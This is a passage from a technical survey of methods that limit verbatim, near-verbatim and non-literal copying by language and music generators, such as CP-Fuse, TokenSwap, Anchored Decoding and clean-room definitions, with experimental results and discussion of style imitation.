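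Suppose the first model has memorized a 50-token passage and gives each token a probability of 0.99. The second model has not memorized it, but each token is a fairly natural continuation, so it gives each one 0.3. It spreads the other 0.7 over the remaining tokens and gives each at least as much as the first model does. The combined model takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each token, which is 0.3 for the copied token and a total of 0.01 for all the others. After renormalizing, the copied token has a probability of 0.3/0.31, or about 0.97. The combined model therefore writes the whole passage about 19 percent of the time, while the second model would do so about seven times in 10²⁷ attempts.

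Vyas and colleagues measured how much each token loosens the limit for two language models with 350 million weights each. The average was about 7 percent of the tokens' entropy, a measure of how hard they are to predict. At that rate, the limit would still fall quickly as a passage got longer. But the two models disagree most on passages that only one has memorized, so the limit loosens most there. In the example above, each token loosens it by about 1.69 bits, or 97 percent of the 1.74 bits by which the second model makes the token unlikely.

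### Taking account of the text so far

*Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (Abad, Donhauser and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with the method CP-Fuse. CP-Fuse also combines two models token by token, but gives less weight to the one that has contributed more to the text so far. In the 50-token example, after ten copied tokens the text has a probability of 0.90 under the first model and 0.000006 under the second. CP-Fuse therefore shifts weight to the second model until the text is, on average, about equally likely under both. If no mixture can achieve this, it uses the second model alone.

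In their experiments, they trained pairs of models on separate sets of 3,000 texts, going through each set 50 times so that the models would memorize it. They used Llama 2 7B for abstracts of mathematics papers and for short stories, and StarCoder 7B for Python code. They then prompted the models with the beginnings of texts from the first set. The table gives the average length, in characters, of the exact matches in the worst 5 percent of cases.

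| Method | Python code | Abstracts | Stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model trained on these texts | 1,470 | 1,398 | 1,316 |
| Model trained on the other set | 43 | 42 | 26 |
| MemFree | 165 | 111 | 64 |
| Fixed equal weights at each token | 273 | 342 | 37 |
| CP-Fuse | 70 | 56 | 28 |

With CP-Fuse, the matches were not much longer than those from a model that had never trained on the texts. Quality hardly changed. The stories were as fluent as before, and 47 percent of the programs CP-Fuse wrote for a set of programming problems passed the tests, compared with 42 to 43 percent for the individual models and 32 percent for MemFree, which sometimes broke programs by changing a variable name.

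Abad and colleagues had made sure that no text was in both sets. Prashant, Ponkshe and Salimi (2025), in *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLMs*, also tested CP-Fuse with overlapping sets. Their unprotected model, Llama 3.2 3B, reproduced 83 percent of a collection of stories exactly. CP-Fuse reduced this to zero when the sets were separate, but only to 49 percent when they overlapped.

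### Borrowing common words from a small model

Prashant and colleagues propose TokenSwap, which doesn't require splitting the data. It combines a large model with a very small one, such as DistilGPT-2, on the theory that models with fewer than 100 million weights memorize very little. The small model supplies the probabilities for 110 common words, such as "the", "in" and "would", and the large model supplies the rest. TokenSwap scales the small model's probabilities so that the common words keep the same total probability they had in the large model.

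Eight of the twenty words in the lighthouse sentence are on the list. Suppose a large model has memorized the sentence and has written "every night so that". It gives the next word, "her", a probability of 0.97, and all the other listed words together 0.01. The small model gives "her" 0.05 and all the listed words, including "her", a total of 0.49. TokenSwap doubles the small model's values to match the large model's total of 0.98, so the probability of "her" falls to 0.10.

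At each listed word, the output has another chance to diverge from the memorized passage. Prashant and colleagues prove that the probability of extracting a passage of l tokens is at most e^(−γ(1−β)l), where γ is the share of tokens on the list and β is the likeliest listed word's average share of the total probability of all listed words. With γ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, the limit for 50 tokens is about 1 in 22,000. The proof assumes that the small model has not memorized the passage and that each listed word disrupts it independently. But a small model may well have memorized a very famous line.

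TokenSwap reduced exact copying from 83 to 0.1 percent in one test, and from 94 to 1.8 percent on abstracts of mathematics papers. Prashant and colleagues also tried the method on Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B without extra training, and report up to ten times less verbatim copying with little effect on scores in standard language tests. Code contains few of the listed words, so it may need its own list.

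### Staying close to a model trained on licensed text

A small model may still have trained on protected works. In *Anchored Decoding*, the safe model is trained only on text that is openly licensed or in the public domain. The user sets a total budget for an output, and the method divides it evenly among the tokens. At each token, it mixes the safe model's probabilities with those of a larger, "risky" model, staying as close to the risky model as the budget allows. Tokens on which the models agree use little of their share, and the rest carries over to later tokens.

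Copying tends to start near the beginning of an output, so the method also checks the prompt for signs of memorization. It finds the five prompt tokens with the highest probability under the risky model relative to the safe one, and deducts their average difference from the budget. If the prompt is the opening of a famous novel, the output may therefore begin with words chosen by the safe model alone. The method enforces the budget at every token, but the budget limits the KL divergence, which is an average, so individual tokens can still be much more likely than under the safe model. A version that limits the largest ratio instead produced more fluent but less accurate text.

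The main experiments used six pairs of models and excerpts from 16 novels still under copyright. Six metrics measured how much the outputs overlapped with the originals, covering both exact and near copies. The table gives the best scores each method achieved while removing at least 75 percent of the difference in copying between the risky model, Llama 3.1 70B, and the safe one, TinyComma 1.8B. Accuracy is the share of factual claims in generated biographies that web searches supported.

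| Method | Accuracy (%) | Fluency (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe model alone | 9 | 3.0 |
| CP-Fuse | 20 | 3.2 |
| MemFree | 37 | 3.2 |
| R-CAD | 37 | 3.4 |
| TokenSwap | 44 | 3.8 |
| Anchored Decoding | 53 | 4.0 |

A system prompt never reached the 75 percent threshold. The comparison puts CP-Fuse at a disadvantage because it works best with two models of similar ability, and the safe model here was much weaker than the risky one. Anchored Decoding slowed generation by a factor of about 1.1, compared with 1.3 for CP-Fuse and TokenSwap.

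The risky model may also assign a token a high probability because it has learned an obscure fact that the safe model hasn't, so the method can suppress facts along with protected text. Openly licensed text can contain protected material. If a blogger quotes a novel and releases the post under an open license, the safe model can memorize the quotation too.

### Copying within the limit

Cohen (2026) argues in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a model can be near access-free and still enable verbatim copying. Cohen considers a user who has never read the works in the training data and knows only their ideas. Those ideas are unprotected, so the user does nothing wrong by putting them in a prompt. Cohen calls a training method tainted if it lets such a user obtain copies from any training set. A definition of copyright protection should exclude tainted methods, but Cohen proves in two ways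 that near access-freeness does not.

One proof uses many prompts, because the limit applies to each answer separately and doesn't restrict what a user can collect from many answers. Suppose the safe model ignores the prompt and writes 20 random bits, giving each possible string a probability of 2⁻²⁰. With k = 20, the main model may write any one of these strings with certainty. It can answer prompt 1 with the first 20 bits of its training data, prompt 2 with the next 20, and so on. At eight bits per character, a novel of 500,000 characters would take 200,000 prompts.

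A smaller budget only slows this down. With k = 0.1, the model can write the correct bit about 53.6 percent of the time, so a user who repeats the prompt often enough can work out which bit is correct.

The other proof needs only one prompt. It applies the construction with two halves to a training method that stores each work under a description of its ideas and returns the work when a prompt matches the description. In the earlier example with three outputs, the first model would then give the copy a probability of 1 and the other outputs 0. Taking the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each output leaves 0.001, 0 and 0, and renormalizing gives the copy a probability of 1. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the construction's budget varies with the prompt and here is about 10 bits, just enough to raise 0.001 to 1.

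A budget that is the same for every prompt would prevent this copy if it were small enough, but it would not stop the leak over many prompts.

Both proofs rely on models designed to leak, so they don't show that ordinary models leak. Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in practice, and Vyas and colleagues had already warned that their method could not rule out infringement in every setting.

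Experiments also provide some evidence of the problem. Cohen discusses an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image generator protected by a variant of the rejection rule. When they used a picture's original caption as the prompt, a single attempt produced an infringing image 0.4 percent of the time, and repeated attempts raised this to 13.6 percent. With specially designed prompts, the figures were 8.5 and 77.4 percent. But this variant kept a fixed share of the images instead of fixing k, so the experiment didn't test the original rule exactly.

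Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object to the legal reasoning behind the definition. In their view, a defendant can't escape liability for copying a work by showing that the same text could have come from somewhere else. Cohen agrees, because a defendant who used the main model had access to the work through it. Any protection must therefore come from making similar outputs rare.

### A clean-room definition

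Cohen's alternative draws on clean-room design, in which engineers receive a description of what a product does but never see the product. If their version resembles the original, they can show that they created it independently.

The definition compares what a user would produce with the real model and with a model trained without a protected work and everything based on it. A user is β-blameless if, for every protected work, the probability of producing something substantially similar to it with the model trained without it is at most β. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has at most a probability κ of copying any protected work with the real model. This bound covers the user's whole interaction with the model, including repeated prompts. Under mild assumptions, the definition excludes tainted methods.

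Cohen proves that differentially private training can meet this definition. Training is differentially private if adding or removing one item of data changes the probability of any resulting model by at most a factor of e^ε, sometimes with a small additional allowance δ. Developers usually achieve this by adding random noise during training. The limit applies to the model itself, so it also applies to anything a user does with the model, however many prompts they use.

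The proof also requires a "golden" dataset, in which no more than one item comes from any protected work. The dataset could include the cover of *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both. If the data draws on N protected works and δ is zero, the guarantee is

κ = (e^ε N + 1)β.

In Cohen's example, a person writing a wedding toast accepts a one-in-ten risk of copying, with ε = 5 and N = 200,000. Cohen says β must then be about 10⁻⁶, but the formula gives about 3 × 10⁻⁹. The difference matters because Cohen conjectures that a careful user can achieve a β of about 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. The formula adds up the risk from every protected work, including those unrelated to a wedding toast, so Cohen expects that a better proof could reduce the dependence on N.

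Cohen considers it hopeless to build a golden dataset large enough to train a general-purpose language model from scratch. A dataset of tens of thousands of items, enough for fine-tuning, might be feasible but expensive. Users also can't check whether they are β-blameless. Cohen admits to having no good explanation for why they should be able to avoid copying, except that people create original work every day despite constant exposure to other people's.

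Cohen proposes that when copying does occur, the provider should pay if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts can determine this by examining the data, without anyone having to judge the user.

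## Near-copies and non-literal copying

A generator can evade a ban on exact fragments by making small changes to a passage and continuing to copy it, as the copies that got past MemFree showed. Lowering the limit helps only a little. At L = 10, changing every tenth word of a 100-word paragraph leaves 90 words in place. At L = 5, which would block a lot of ordinary prose, changing every fifth word still leaves 80.

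A near-copy is a passage that differs from the original by no more than a chosen edit distance, such as one edit for every ten symbols. Edit distance is the smallest number of symbols that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one passage into the other.

Non-literal copying can keep a melody or a plot while changing nearly every note or word. *CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) describes it as similarity at a higher level of abstraction than the wording.

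To catch near-copies or non-literal copying, a constraint has to compare works in a form that ignores the differences between the copy and the original. Ignoring those differences will also make some unrelated works match.

### A melody in another key

Transposing a melody (moving it to another key) can change every pitch and still leave the tune easy to recognize. The table shows the first fourteen notes of "Frère Jacques" in two keys, followed by the intervals between neighboring notes in semitones, the distance from one piano key to the next.

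| Version | Notes or intervals |
| --- | --- |
| In C | C D E C C D E C E F G E F G |
| In D | D E F♯ D D E F♯ D F♯ G A F♯ G A |
| Intervals in both keys | +2 +2 −4 0 +2 +2 −4 +4 +1 +2 −3 +1 +2 |

The two versions never share more than two pitches in a row (D and E), so the second would pass a ban on copying three or more consecutive pitches. Their intervals are identical, so a ban on copying runs of intervals would catch it.

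But a ban on intervals would also block a lot of common material. "Joy to the World" begins with the eight notes of a descending major scale. If it were in the corpus, a ban on copying seven consecutive intervals would forbid that scale in every key and rhythm, while a ban on copying eight consecutive pitches would forbid it only in the original key.

In the twelve-key experiment, Pachet kept the pitches and instead extended the list of forbidden fragments to cover all twelve versions of the Bach Prelude, from six semitones below the original to five above. If the ban had covered only the original, the generator could have copied the Prelude in another key, such as E flat.

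Each generated melody had 64 notes, with every eighth note fixed in advance, and satisfied the ban. The last column counts the transitions between pairs of contexts and automaton states, which determine how much computation the backward pass requires.

| L | Longest copied run, in notes | Transitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4 | 1,587,777 |
| 6 | 5 | 2,245,042 |
| 7 | 6 | 2,610,565 |
| 8 | 7 | 2,824,222 |

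In a separate run, Pachet compared the twelve-key corpus with the original alone. The number of transitions rose from 82,491 to 1,968,532, a nearly 24-fold increase for twelve times as much music. The backward pass took 0.47 seconds instead of 0.02, which is still fast, but the Prelude is a short piece.

The program doesn't have to store the transposed versions, because it can calculate their counts from the original, but this doesn't reduce the number of transitions. Much of the extra work repeats the same material in different keys, but Pachet could reuse only part of it because the fixed notes were specific pitches. An automaton for intervals would need each forbidden fragment only once, but it would also have to track the current pitch to place a C at a fixed point.

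Because the twelve versions include each key only once, they also miss a passage that the generator moves up a whole octave, unless one of them happens to contain the result. A ban on intervals would catch it. If L is 5 for pitches, or the equivalent four for intervals, neither method catches a transposed melody in which the generator has also altered every fifth note.

### How much composers borrow from one another

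*A Good Algorithm Does Not Steal* (Yin, Reuben and colleagues, 2021) quotes a complaint from a user of Music Transformer. After running the program twenty times, the user had found note-for-note passages from well-known classical melodies, and wanted a check against copying more than six or eight notes in a row. A member of the Google team behind the program replied that it was hard to rule out copies completely, partly because "too similar" had no clear definition.

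Yin and colleagues propose using human practice to define copying. Their "originality report" first measures how much composers in a given style borrow from themselves and each other, then checks whether a program borrows more.

To measure similarity in a way that tolerates small changes to a melody, Yin and colleagues treat each note as a point on a graph, with its starting time on one axis and its pitch on the other. The program slides one excerpt over the other to find the position where the most points coincide, then divides the number of matches by the number of points in the larger excerpt. If a composer fills the gap between C and E with a D, the graph gains one unmatched point and the others stay in place. A list of intervals is more fragile, because the same D replaces one interval of +4 with two of +2.

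Sliding the points up or down makes the score independent of key. The pitch axis also ignores sharps and flats, so a tune still matches if it changes from major to minor. The measure is less reliable when the rhythm changes. If a copy doubles the length of every note, most starting times no longer line up, whereas a list of intervals would be unchanged.

An excerpt's originality is 1 minus its highest similarity score against any excerpt in the comparison set. Yin and colleagues took 50 four-bar excerpts from seven fast first movements of string quartets by Haydn, Mozart and Beethoven, and compared them with 64 other such movements by the same composers. The average originality was 0.699 (95 percent confidence interval 0.672 to 0.725), meaning that about 30 percent of the notes in a typical excerpt lined up with its closest match in another movement.

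They then trained two programs on the 64 movements and had each generate 30 excerpts. The average originality of the excerpts from MAIA Markov, which is based on a Markov model, stayed within the interval, while the average for Music Transformer was below it throughout.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the confidence interval describes the average of the human excerpts, not their range. An ordinary human excerpt could fall well below 0.672. Yin and colleagues also tracked Music Transformer throughout its training, and its average stayed mostly within the interval. Its least original excerpts are better evidence. When they trained it well past the usual stopping point, it produced an excerpt with an originality of 9.9 percent, which closely followed two bars of a Beethoven quartet.

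The score also counts commonplace notes the same as distinctive ones. At the usual stopping point, most of Music Transformer's excerpts with an originality below 50 percent repeated a single note, as Classical quartets often do. In a comparison of a bar of Haydn with a bar of Mozart, 15 of the 19 notes lined up, for a similarity of 0.79, but both bars contain a kind of phrase ending that many Classical pieces share. A constraint that blocked every bar with a similarity above 0.75 would have prevented one of these composers from using that common ending here.

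### A paragraph with every tenth word replaced

Near-copies of text can arise even when no one is trying to disguise copying. The version of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that Lemley and Cooper obtained from Llama 3.1 70B was a 99.2 percent match for the book. Most of the differences were in formatting and spelling, because the model wrote American English and the comparison copy was British.

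A constraint based on edit distance would detect a paragraph with every tenth word replaced, but it would also match formulaic writing. A weather forecast might read, "Tomorrow will be mostly cloudy, with a high near 60 and light winds from the west in the late afternoon." On another day, a forecaster might change "60" to "65" and "west" to "south", which is two changes in twenty words, the same rate as in the altered paragraph. Contracts, recipes and sports results pose the same problem.

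Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, used edit distance to measure near-copies, not to block them. They gave a model 50 tokens of a text from its training data and estimated the probability that its continuation would be within five edits of the next 50 tokens, or one edit per ten tokens. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 1 in 1,000 when the model chose each token from its 40 most likely options.

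Near-copies are difficult to handle because each passage has so many. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10¹² ways to replace at most two tokens out of 50, before counting insertions, deletions or further replacements. Estimating the probability of a near-copy by generating samples and counting would take about 100,000 samples to be reliable at the threshold of 1 in 1,000.

Cooper and his co-authors used beam search instead. The program extends several continuations at once and keeps only the 20 most probable after each token. It then adds up the probabilities of the near-copies it has found. The total is a lower bound because the search may miss some. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14 percent chance of writing the exact continuation and at least a 72 percent chance of writing it with no more than five edits.

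The test covered 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B. The table gives the percentage of passages that counted as extractable.

| Method | Exact matches only | Up to five edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 0.61 | 1.62 |
| Probability of at least 1 in 1,000 | 1.42 | 2.57 |

Most earlier studies used greedy decoding and exact matches, which together found less than a quarter of the passages in the last cell. Rates were near zero for Wikipedia passages written after the model's training, so the looser test was not just picking up text that is easy to guess.

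Exact matching missed more passages in larger models. In *The Great Gatsby*, 76 passages were extractable only as near-copies from Llama 2 7B, compared with 1,606 from Llama 2 70B. Those 1,606 were more than a third of all the passages that the test could extract from the 70B model. For 1,289 of them, the exact continuation had a probability of zero because at least one of its tokens was not among the model's top 40 choices. One passage that fell below the threshold for exact copying had an 86 percent chance of appearing as a near-copy.

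Many of the edits were trivial. One continuation had "money— that" where the book has "money—that", and the extra space prevented an exact match. BloomScrub would catch copies like this one without measuring edit distance, but not copies with replaced words.

### A story in new words

Suppose someone retells the lighthouse story with new names and no sentence in common with the original. The retelling's edit distance from the original would be close to that of an unrelated story. To detect the copy, a constraint would need a list of the characters and events, such as "a lighthouse keeper sets her clock back every night" and "she is waiting for her brother's ship".

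The result depends on how general the list is. The entry "A woman waiting for a man at sea uses a nightly trick to hold off the truth" would cover a retelling in which the keeper tears pages from a calendar. It would also nearly cover the *Odyssey*, in which Penelope waits for Odysseus and secretly unpicks her weaving every night to put off choosing another husband. A more detailed entry would exclude the *Odyssey*, but it would also miss the calendar version.

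Chen and colleagues tested models for non-literal copying with 118 novels still under copyright. They had GPT-4 pick out about twenty important events from a study guide's summary of each novel. They then gave a model the opening of a story based on one of those events and told it to write an original story. A second, smaller model checked which of the novel's events appeared in the result. The story counted as copying events if it contained more than five of them, and as copying characters if it contained more than three of the novel's characters who were not named in the prompt.

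The test for literal copying gave the model 200 words from one of 16 novels and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 almost exactly. Llama 3 8B did so in only 0.2 percent of cases, but 2.3 percent of its stories copied events and 4.5 percent copied characters. GPT-4 Turbo copied literally less often than GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.4 versus 2.0 percent), but it copied events more often (3.4 versus 1.5 percent) and characters more often (4.5 versus 1.4 percent).

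They also tested defenses, including MemFree. The table gives their results for Llama 3 70B. The literal and non-literal tests used different books and prompts, so the results are best compared within each column.

| Defense | Literal copying (%) | Events (%) | Characters (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.5 | 6.9 | 15.6 |
| System prompt against copying | 11.0 | 5.9 | 15.0 |
| MemFree | 0.6 | 7.2 | 15.5 |
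| Meta's version trained to follow instructions | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4.2 |

MemFree removed nearly all the literal copying and left non-literal copying about the same, as it did with the other models in the test. Only Meta's further training produced a large reduction in all three measures of copying. Meta has not published the data for that training, so it isn't clear what caused the improvement. The trained model also scored lower on factual questions about the books, down from 40.0 to 30.2. Similar training of Mixtral 8x7B cut literal copying from 1.0 to 0.1 percent, but event copying rose from 1.3 to 2.0 percent.

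The character test looks only for names, so it would miss a retelling that renamed everyone, and a common first name can match by accident. The event test is less exact. Human annotators who checked a sample found that the smaller model had caught 87 percent of the events present, but about a third of the events it reported were not in the story. Requiring more than five events allows for some of these errors.

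### Results on newer models

Newer models rarely copy long runs of words when they write fiction. *StoryScope* (2026) compared about 50,000 stories by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with paired human stories. Depending on the model, 0.4 to 1.2 percent of the stories shared a run of 13 or more words that was unlikely to be due to chance. Between 0.07 and 0.32 percent met a stricter test for near-verbatim copying, which required several shared phrases and an exact run of at least 30 tokens.

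Models do sometimes retell existing plots, at least when the prompt names a famous story. Adeeba, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual in Name Only?*, gave GPT-5.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Qwen3-Max only the titles of seven classic English short stories and asked for a story to go with each. Of the 21 results in English, 38 percent were faithful retellings of the original. A title like "The Monkey's Paw" can easily look like a request for that story, so the figure doesn't show how often models retell a plot unprompted.

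Adeeba and her co-authors ran their main experiment in Urdu, where the three models also wrote stories from the titles of fables. All three reproduced the whole plot of "The Tortoise and the Hare", but none reproduced "The Fool Donkey", which exists in many versions. The researchers conclude that models memorize a plot when it circulates in one stable form. If so, models would be more likely to reproduce the plot of a modern novel than that of a folk tale, because the novel's plot has a single official version.

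Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, had a language model score similarity of plot, character, scene and setting, along with features of style. They trained small Llama 3.2 models on translations of old Dutch novels, and similarity to the novels rose on every measure. Unlearning then reduced it substantially but did not remove it. The models had already shown some similarity to the novels before this training, so part of any score may reflect conventions that many stories share.

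Language models tend to write similar stories. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared narratives by ten models and by human writers. Only 9 to 17 percent of the models' stories were judged closer to a human story than to another model's. If a protected novel uses a plot that is common in models' stories, a filter for that plot could block many stories not derived from the novel.

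### What happens to the guarantee

Comparing intervals or adding transpositions preserves the guarantee of the maximum-order constraint. A match between two runs of intervals is exact, so an automaton can check for it as the program writes.

Edit distance is just as definite, but much harder to enforce. In principle, the forbidden set is still finite, so an automaton for it exists. Listing 10¹² variants of each passage is infeasible, but the automaton for a single passage can be built without the list. If the only edits are replacements, it records only the position in the passage and the number of changes so far, which takes about 300 states for 50 tokens and up to five changes. Cooper and his co-authors track edits in a similar way in one version of their search, and drop a continuation once it has too many, but they know in advance which passage to look for. A safeguard would have to keep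 separate counts for every passage in the corpus that the output might be copying, and the number of possible combinations soon becomes unmanageable.

No comparable calculation exists for plots. The same event can be worded in any number of ways, so a person or a program has to judge whether a story contains it. The operator can promise only that the judge flagged none of the released stories, because the judge may have missed a copied plot.

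That promise depends on how reliably the judge can compare stories, and people often disagree about such comparisons. Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, asked annotators which of two story summaries was closer to a third, considering events, outcomes and themes. Agreement was low, at 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of 44 automated systems chose the official answer 78 percent of the time, about as often as a single annotator would. Counting shared words gave the official answer 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The organizers had kept only cases on which two language models disagreed, so ordinary comparisons should be easier. But a filter would face hard cases too, especially if users tried to get around it.

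Paraphrased copying is also harder to predict from a model's internal states. *ISACL* (2025) used the internal states of Llama 3.1 70B to predict whether the model would copy a text, and the predictions were less accurate for paraphrased copies than for literal ones.

A system can prevent a forbidden run of ten tokens by blocking the token that would complete it. A copied plot has no such token, because the resemblance builds up over many events, each of which may be harmless alone. The system therefore has to review a finished draft, as BloomScrub does.

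Character names are an exception because an operator can add them to the list of forbidden fragments. An automaton can then guarantee that no story contains the name "Hermione Granger", but it would also block a book review that mentions her and allow a story about a clever young witch called Harriet Grange.

An operator can combine these methods by enforcing a length limit at every token and having a judge review the finished story. Users and copyright holders would then have a firm guarantee about shared runs of words, but only an estimated error rate for shared plots. To estimate that rate, the operator would need stories that people had already sorted into copies and originals, and Hatzel and colleagues found that people often disagree about the hard cases.

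## Style imitation when copying is forbidden

The researchers who devised the maximum-order constraint wanted better imitations. With a short context, a Markov model imitates a composer's style poorly, and with a long one it copies the corpus. Pachet, Roy and Carré (2020), in *Assisted music creation with Flow Machines*, explain that the constraint let them use longer contexts, and so imitate more closely, without plagiarizing. Flow Machines, a research project at Sony and the Sorbonne from 2012 to 2017, built composing tools for musicians. Since the constraint was designed to help a program imitate, there is little reason to expect it to protect an artist's style.

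### Two meanings of style

These programs model a style as the short-range patterns that an artist's works share, such as which notes, chords or words tend to follow one another. *Markov Constraints for Generating Lyrics with Style* (Barbieri, Pachet and colleagues, 2012) claims only that Markov models capture elements of a style "at least in a first approximation".

Sakellariou and colleagues add that imitation also means developing new material that resembles the old. Suppose that in a corpus B often follows A, C often follows B, and C often comes two notes after A, but the sequence ABC never occurs. A model that learns these three pairs is likely to generate ABC, which is new but fits the style.

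Critics and artists usually mean more than this by style. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, quote Sobel's description of style as "a constellation of expressive choices" that can extend over a whole group of works. They also asked people to compare imitations of well-known authors and explain their preferences. Trained writers discussed narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and how these served the meaning. Readers without training mostly mentioned flow, organization and clarity.

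The piano tuner sentence in the opening section imitates the lighthouse sentence in the critics' sense, but the resemblance would hardly show up in a count of neighboring words.

Automatic measures of style can also disagree. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) tested how well language models imitated Proust, Céline and Yourcenar. It ranked the models with a classifier based on runs of three to five symbols and with a broader measure of each author's profile, and the two rankings partly differed. A model can therefore reproduce an author's surface habits better than the rest of the style, or the reverse.

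### Why a length limit leaves style intact

The case against using a length limit to protect style is short:

- A generator learns a style mostly as short patterns.
- A length limit forbids only long copied passages.
- A generator can therefore obey the limit and still imitate the style.

There is good evidence that short patterns carry much of a musical style. Sakellariou and colleagues trained a maximum entropy model only on single notes and pairs of notes up to 30 places apart in a Bach partita. Its output contained Bach's patterns of up to six notes at roughly the right frequencies. An order-1 Markov model, which uses only adjacent pairs, reproduced the frequencies of neighboring notes but lost most of the information about notes five places apart. Sakellariou and colleagues also warn that listeners won't recognize the style if the borrowed patterns are too short.

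Style also includes longer structure, which Markov models mostly lack. "Mafia Love", a Flow Machines song inspired by 1960s pop, has almost no repetition, which Pachet and colleagues concede sounds strange at first. In 2014, Pachet and Roy were still working on ways to impose common song forms such as AABA, in which the opening section returns after a contrasting one.

Some stylistic habits span a whole book, which weakens the claim that style consists of short patterns but doesn't make a limit on the length of copied passages any more protective. Agatha Christie's habit of gathering the suspects before naming the murderer takes a whole book to set up, yet a new mystery can use it without repeating any of her sentences. A length limit would allow the new mystery because it forbids long copied passages, not long-range habits.

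Some marks of style are long phrases repeated word for word. The *Odyssey* uses the same line about rosy-fingered dawn many times. A generator trained on a translation that keeps the repetition could not produce the full line under a strict enough limit on copying, even though the line would be useful in any parody of Homer.

A limit can also affect the short patterns it permits. A very low limit can weaken an imitation by making the output blander. For example, the strict ban on copying from Bach's Prelude left Pachet's generator relying on contexts of two notes. An operator who used a very low limit to protect a style would also lose much of the generator's quality.

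Pachet doesn't consider the constraint a complete answer to style imitation. In his May 2026 paper, he writes that the main risk of controlled generation is that people will use it to "imitate protected styles or produce derivative material".

### Evans, Dylan and the Beatles

Pachet and Roy's lead sheet imitates Bill Evans's style without borrowing any fragment longer than six beats. Every step from one note and chord to the next had to occur in one of Evans's songs at the same position in the bar, so the lead sheet consists entirely of his transitions.

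To test whether such music keeps its style, Pachet and Roy trained a classifier to tell composers apart and gave it generated lead sheets. They report, without figures, that it identified the intended composer about as accurately as it did for real songs, and that a length limit did not significantly reduce its accuracy. The classifier, like the generator, was a Markov model, so it identified style by the same kind of pattern the generator had learned. In informal trials, trained musicians also recognized their favorite composers, but Pachet and Roy did not know how familiar the musicians were with the songs in the corpus.

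In the Dylan example, the words and the form of the song come from different artists. Barbieri and colleagues trained an order-2 model on 12,408 lines by Bob Dylan, about 96,000 words, and used it to write new lyrics for the Beatles song "Yesterday". Each line had to match the stresses of the corresponding Beatles line and follow the original rhyme scheme. Its sequence of parts of speech came from a line by Dylan. The program offered five versions of each line, and a person chose one.

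One line of the result, "Wind is blowing in the light in your alleyway", combines words from "Blowin' in the Wind" and "Subterranean Homesick Blues". Barbieri and colleagues expected Dylan's fans to recognize them easily, but this was only an illustration. In their formal experiment, 12 volunteers rated 48 short poems for grammar and relevance to a title, not for resemblance to Dylan. The program also had no limit on the length of copied passages, so the example doesn't show how much of Dylan's style would remain under such a limit.

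Flow Machines produced a better-known imitation, "Daddy's Car", in 2016. The program learned from 45 late Beatles songs and generated the melody and chords. Benoît Carré, who records as SKYGGE, wrote the lyrics and did most of the orchestration. Pachet and colleagues call the song a pastiche because it openly reuses typical patterns of the style without attempting novelty. In the middle of the song, the chords move over a bass line that descends in semitones, as they do in the introduction to "Michelle". This pattern is in D minor in "Michelle" but in A minor in "Daddy's Car", so a list of forbidden fragments taken from "Michelle" in its original key would not block it.

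Another song, "Lunar", came from a model trained on about ten songs by Miles Davis. It also borrowed the structure of Davis's "Solar", a practice that Pachet and colleagues jokingly call "templagiarism". The borrowing is deliberate and affects the whole song, but a limit on copied notes would not detect it.

Listeners' reactions to these songs are harder to interpret. *Beyond the Fence*, a musical staged in London in 2016, included songs composed with the Flow Machines software. A model trained mostly on Broadway shows generated one of them, "Scratch That Itch". A critic wrote that the song recalled Gilbert and Sullivan, whose style is not obviously that of the training corpus.

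### Trained writers against tuned models

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) report the most detailed test of literary imitation in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They chose 50 authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, and hired 28 writers from leading American graduate programs to imitate them in excerpts of up to 450 words. The writers received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the excerpt should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material.

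For 30 of the authors, all living, the researchers also bought the complete works and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author. They cut the books into short excerpts, had a model summarize each one, and trained the copy to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. They left the excerpts that the test was based on out of the training data.

Readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one by a human writer and one by a model, without knowing which was which. For the question about style, they also saw the real author's excerpt. The 28 writers served as expert readers but never judged their own work. Another 516 readers had college degrees but no special training in literature.

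Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 8.16 in favor of the fine-tuned models corresponds to a win rate of 74 percent, not eight wins for every loss, because it divides the odds of choosing the model's excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. The table converts all the ratios to win rates.

| Readers | Question | Prompted models chosen (%) | Fine-tuned models chosen (%) |
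| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 29 | 74 |
| Trained writers | Better written | 27 | 58 |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51 | 80 |
| General readers | Better written | 57 | 70 |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference on both questions. Readers preferred the fine-tuned model's style for 29 of the 30 authors, so a few easy authors don't explain the result. Authors with more published text were no easier to imitate. Fine-tuning also removed features that mark prose as machine-written, such as a high density of clichés. A commercial detector flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts as machine-written, but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones.

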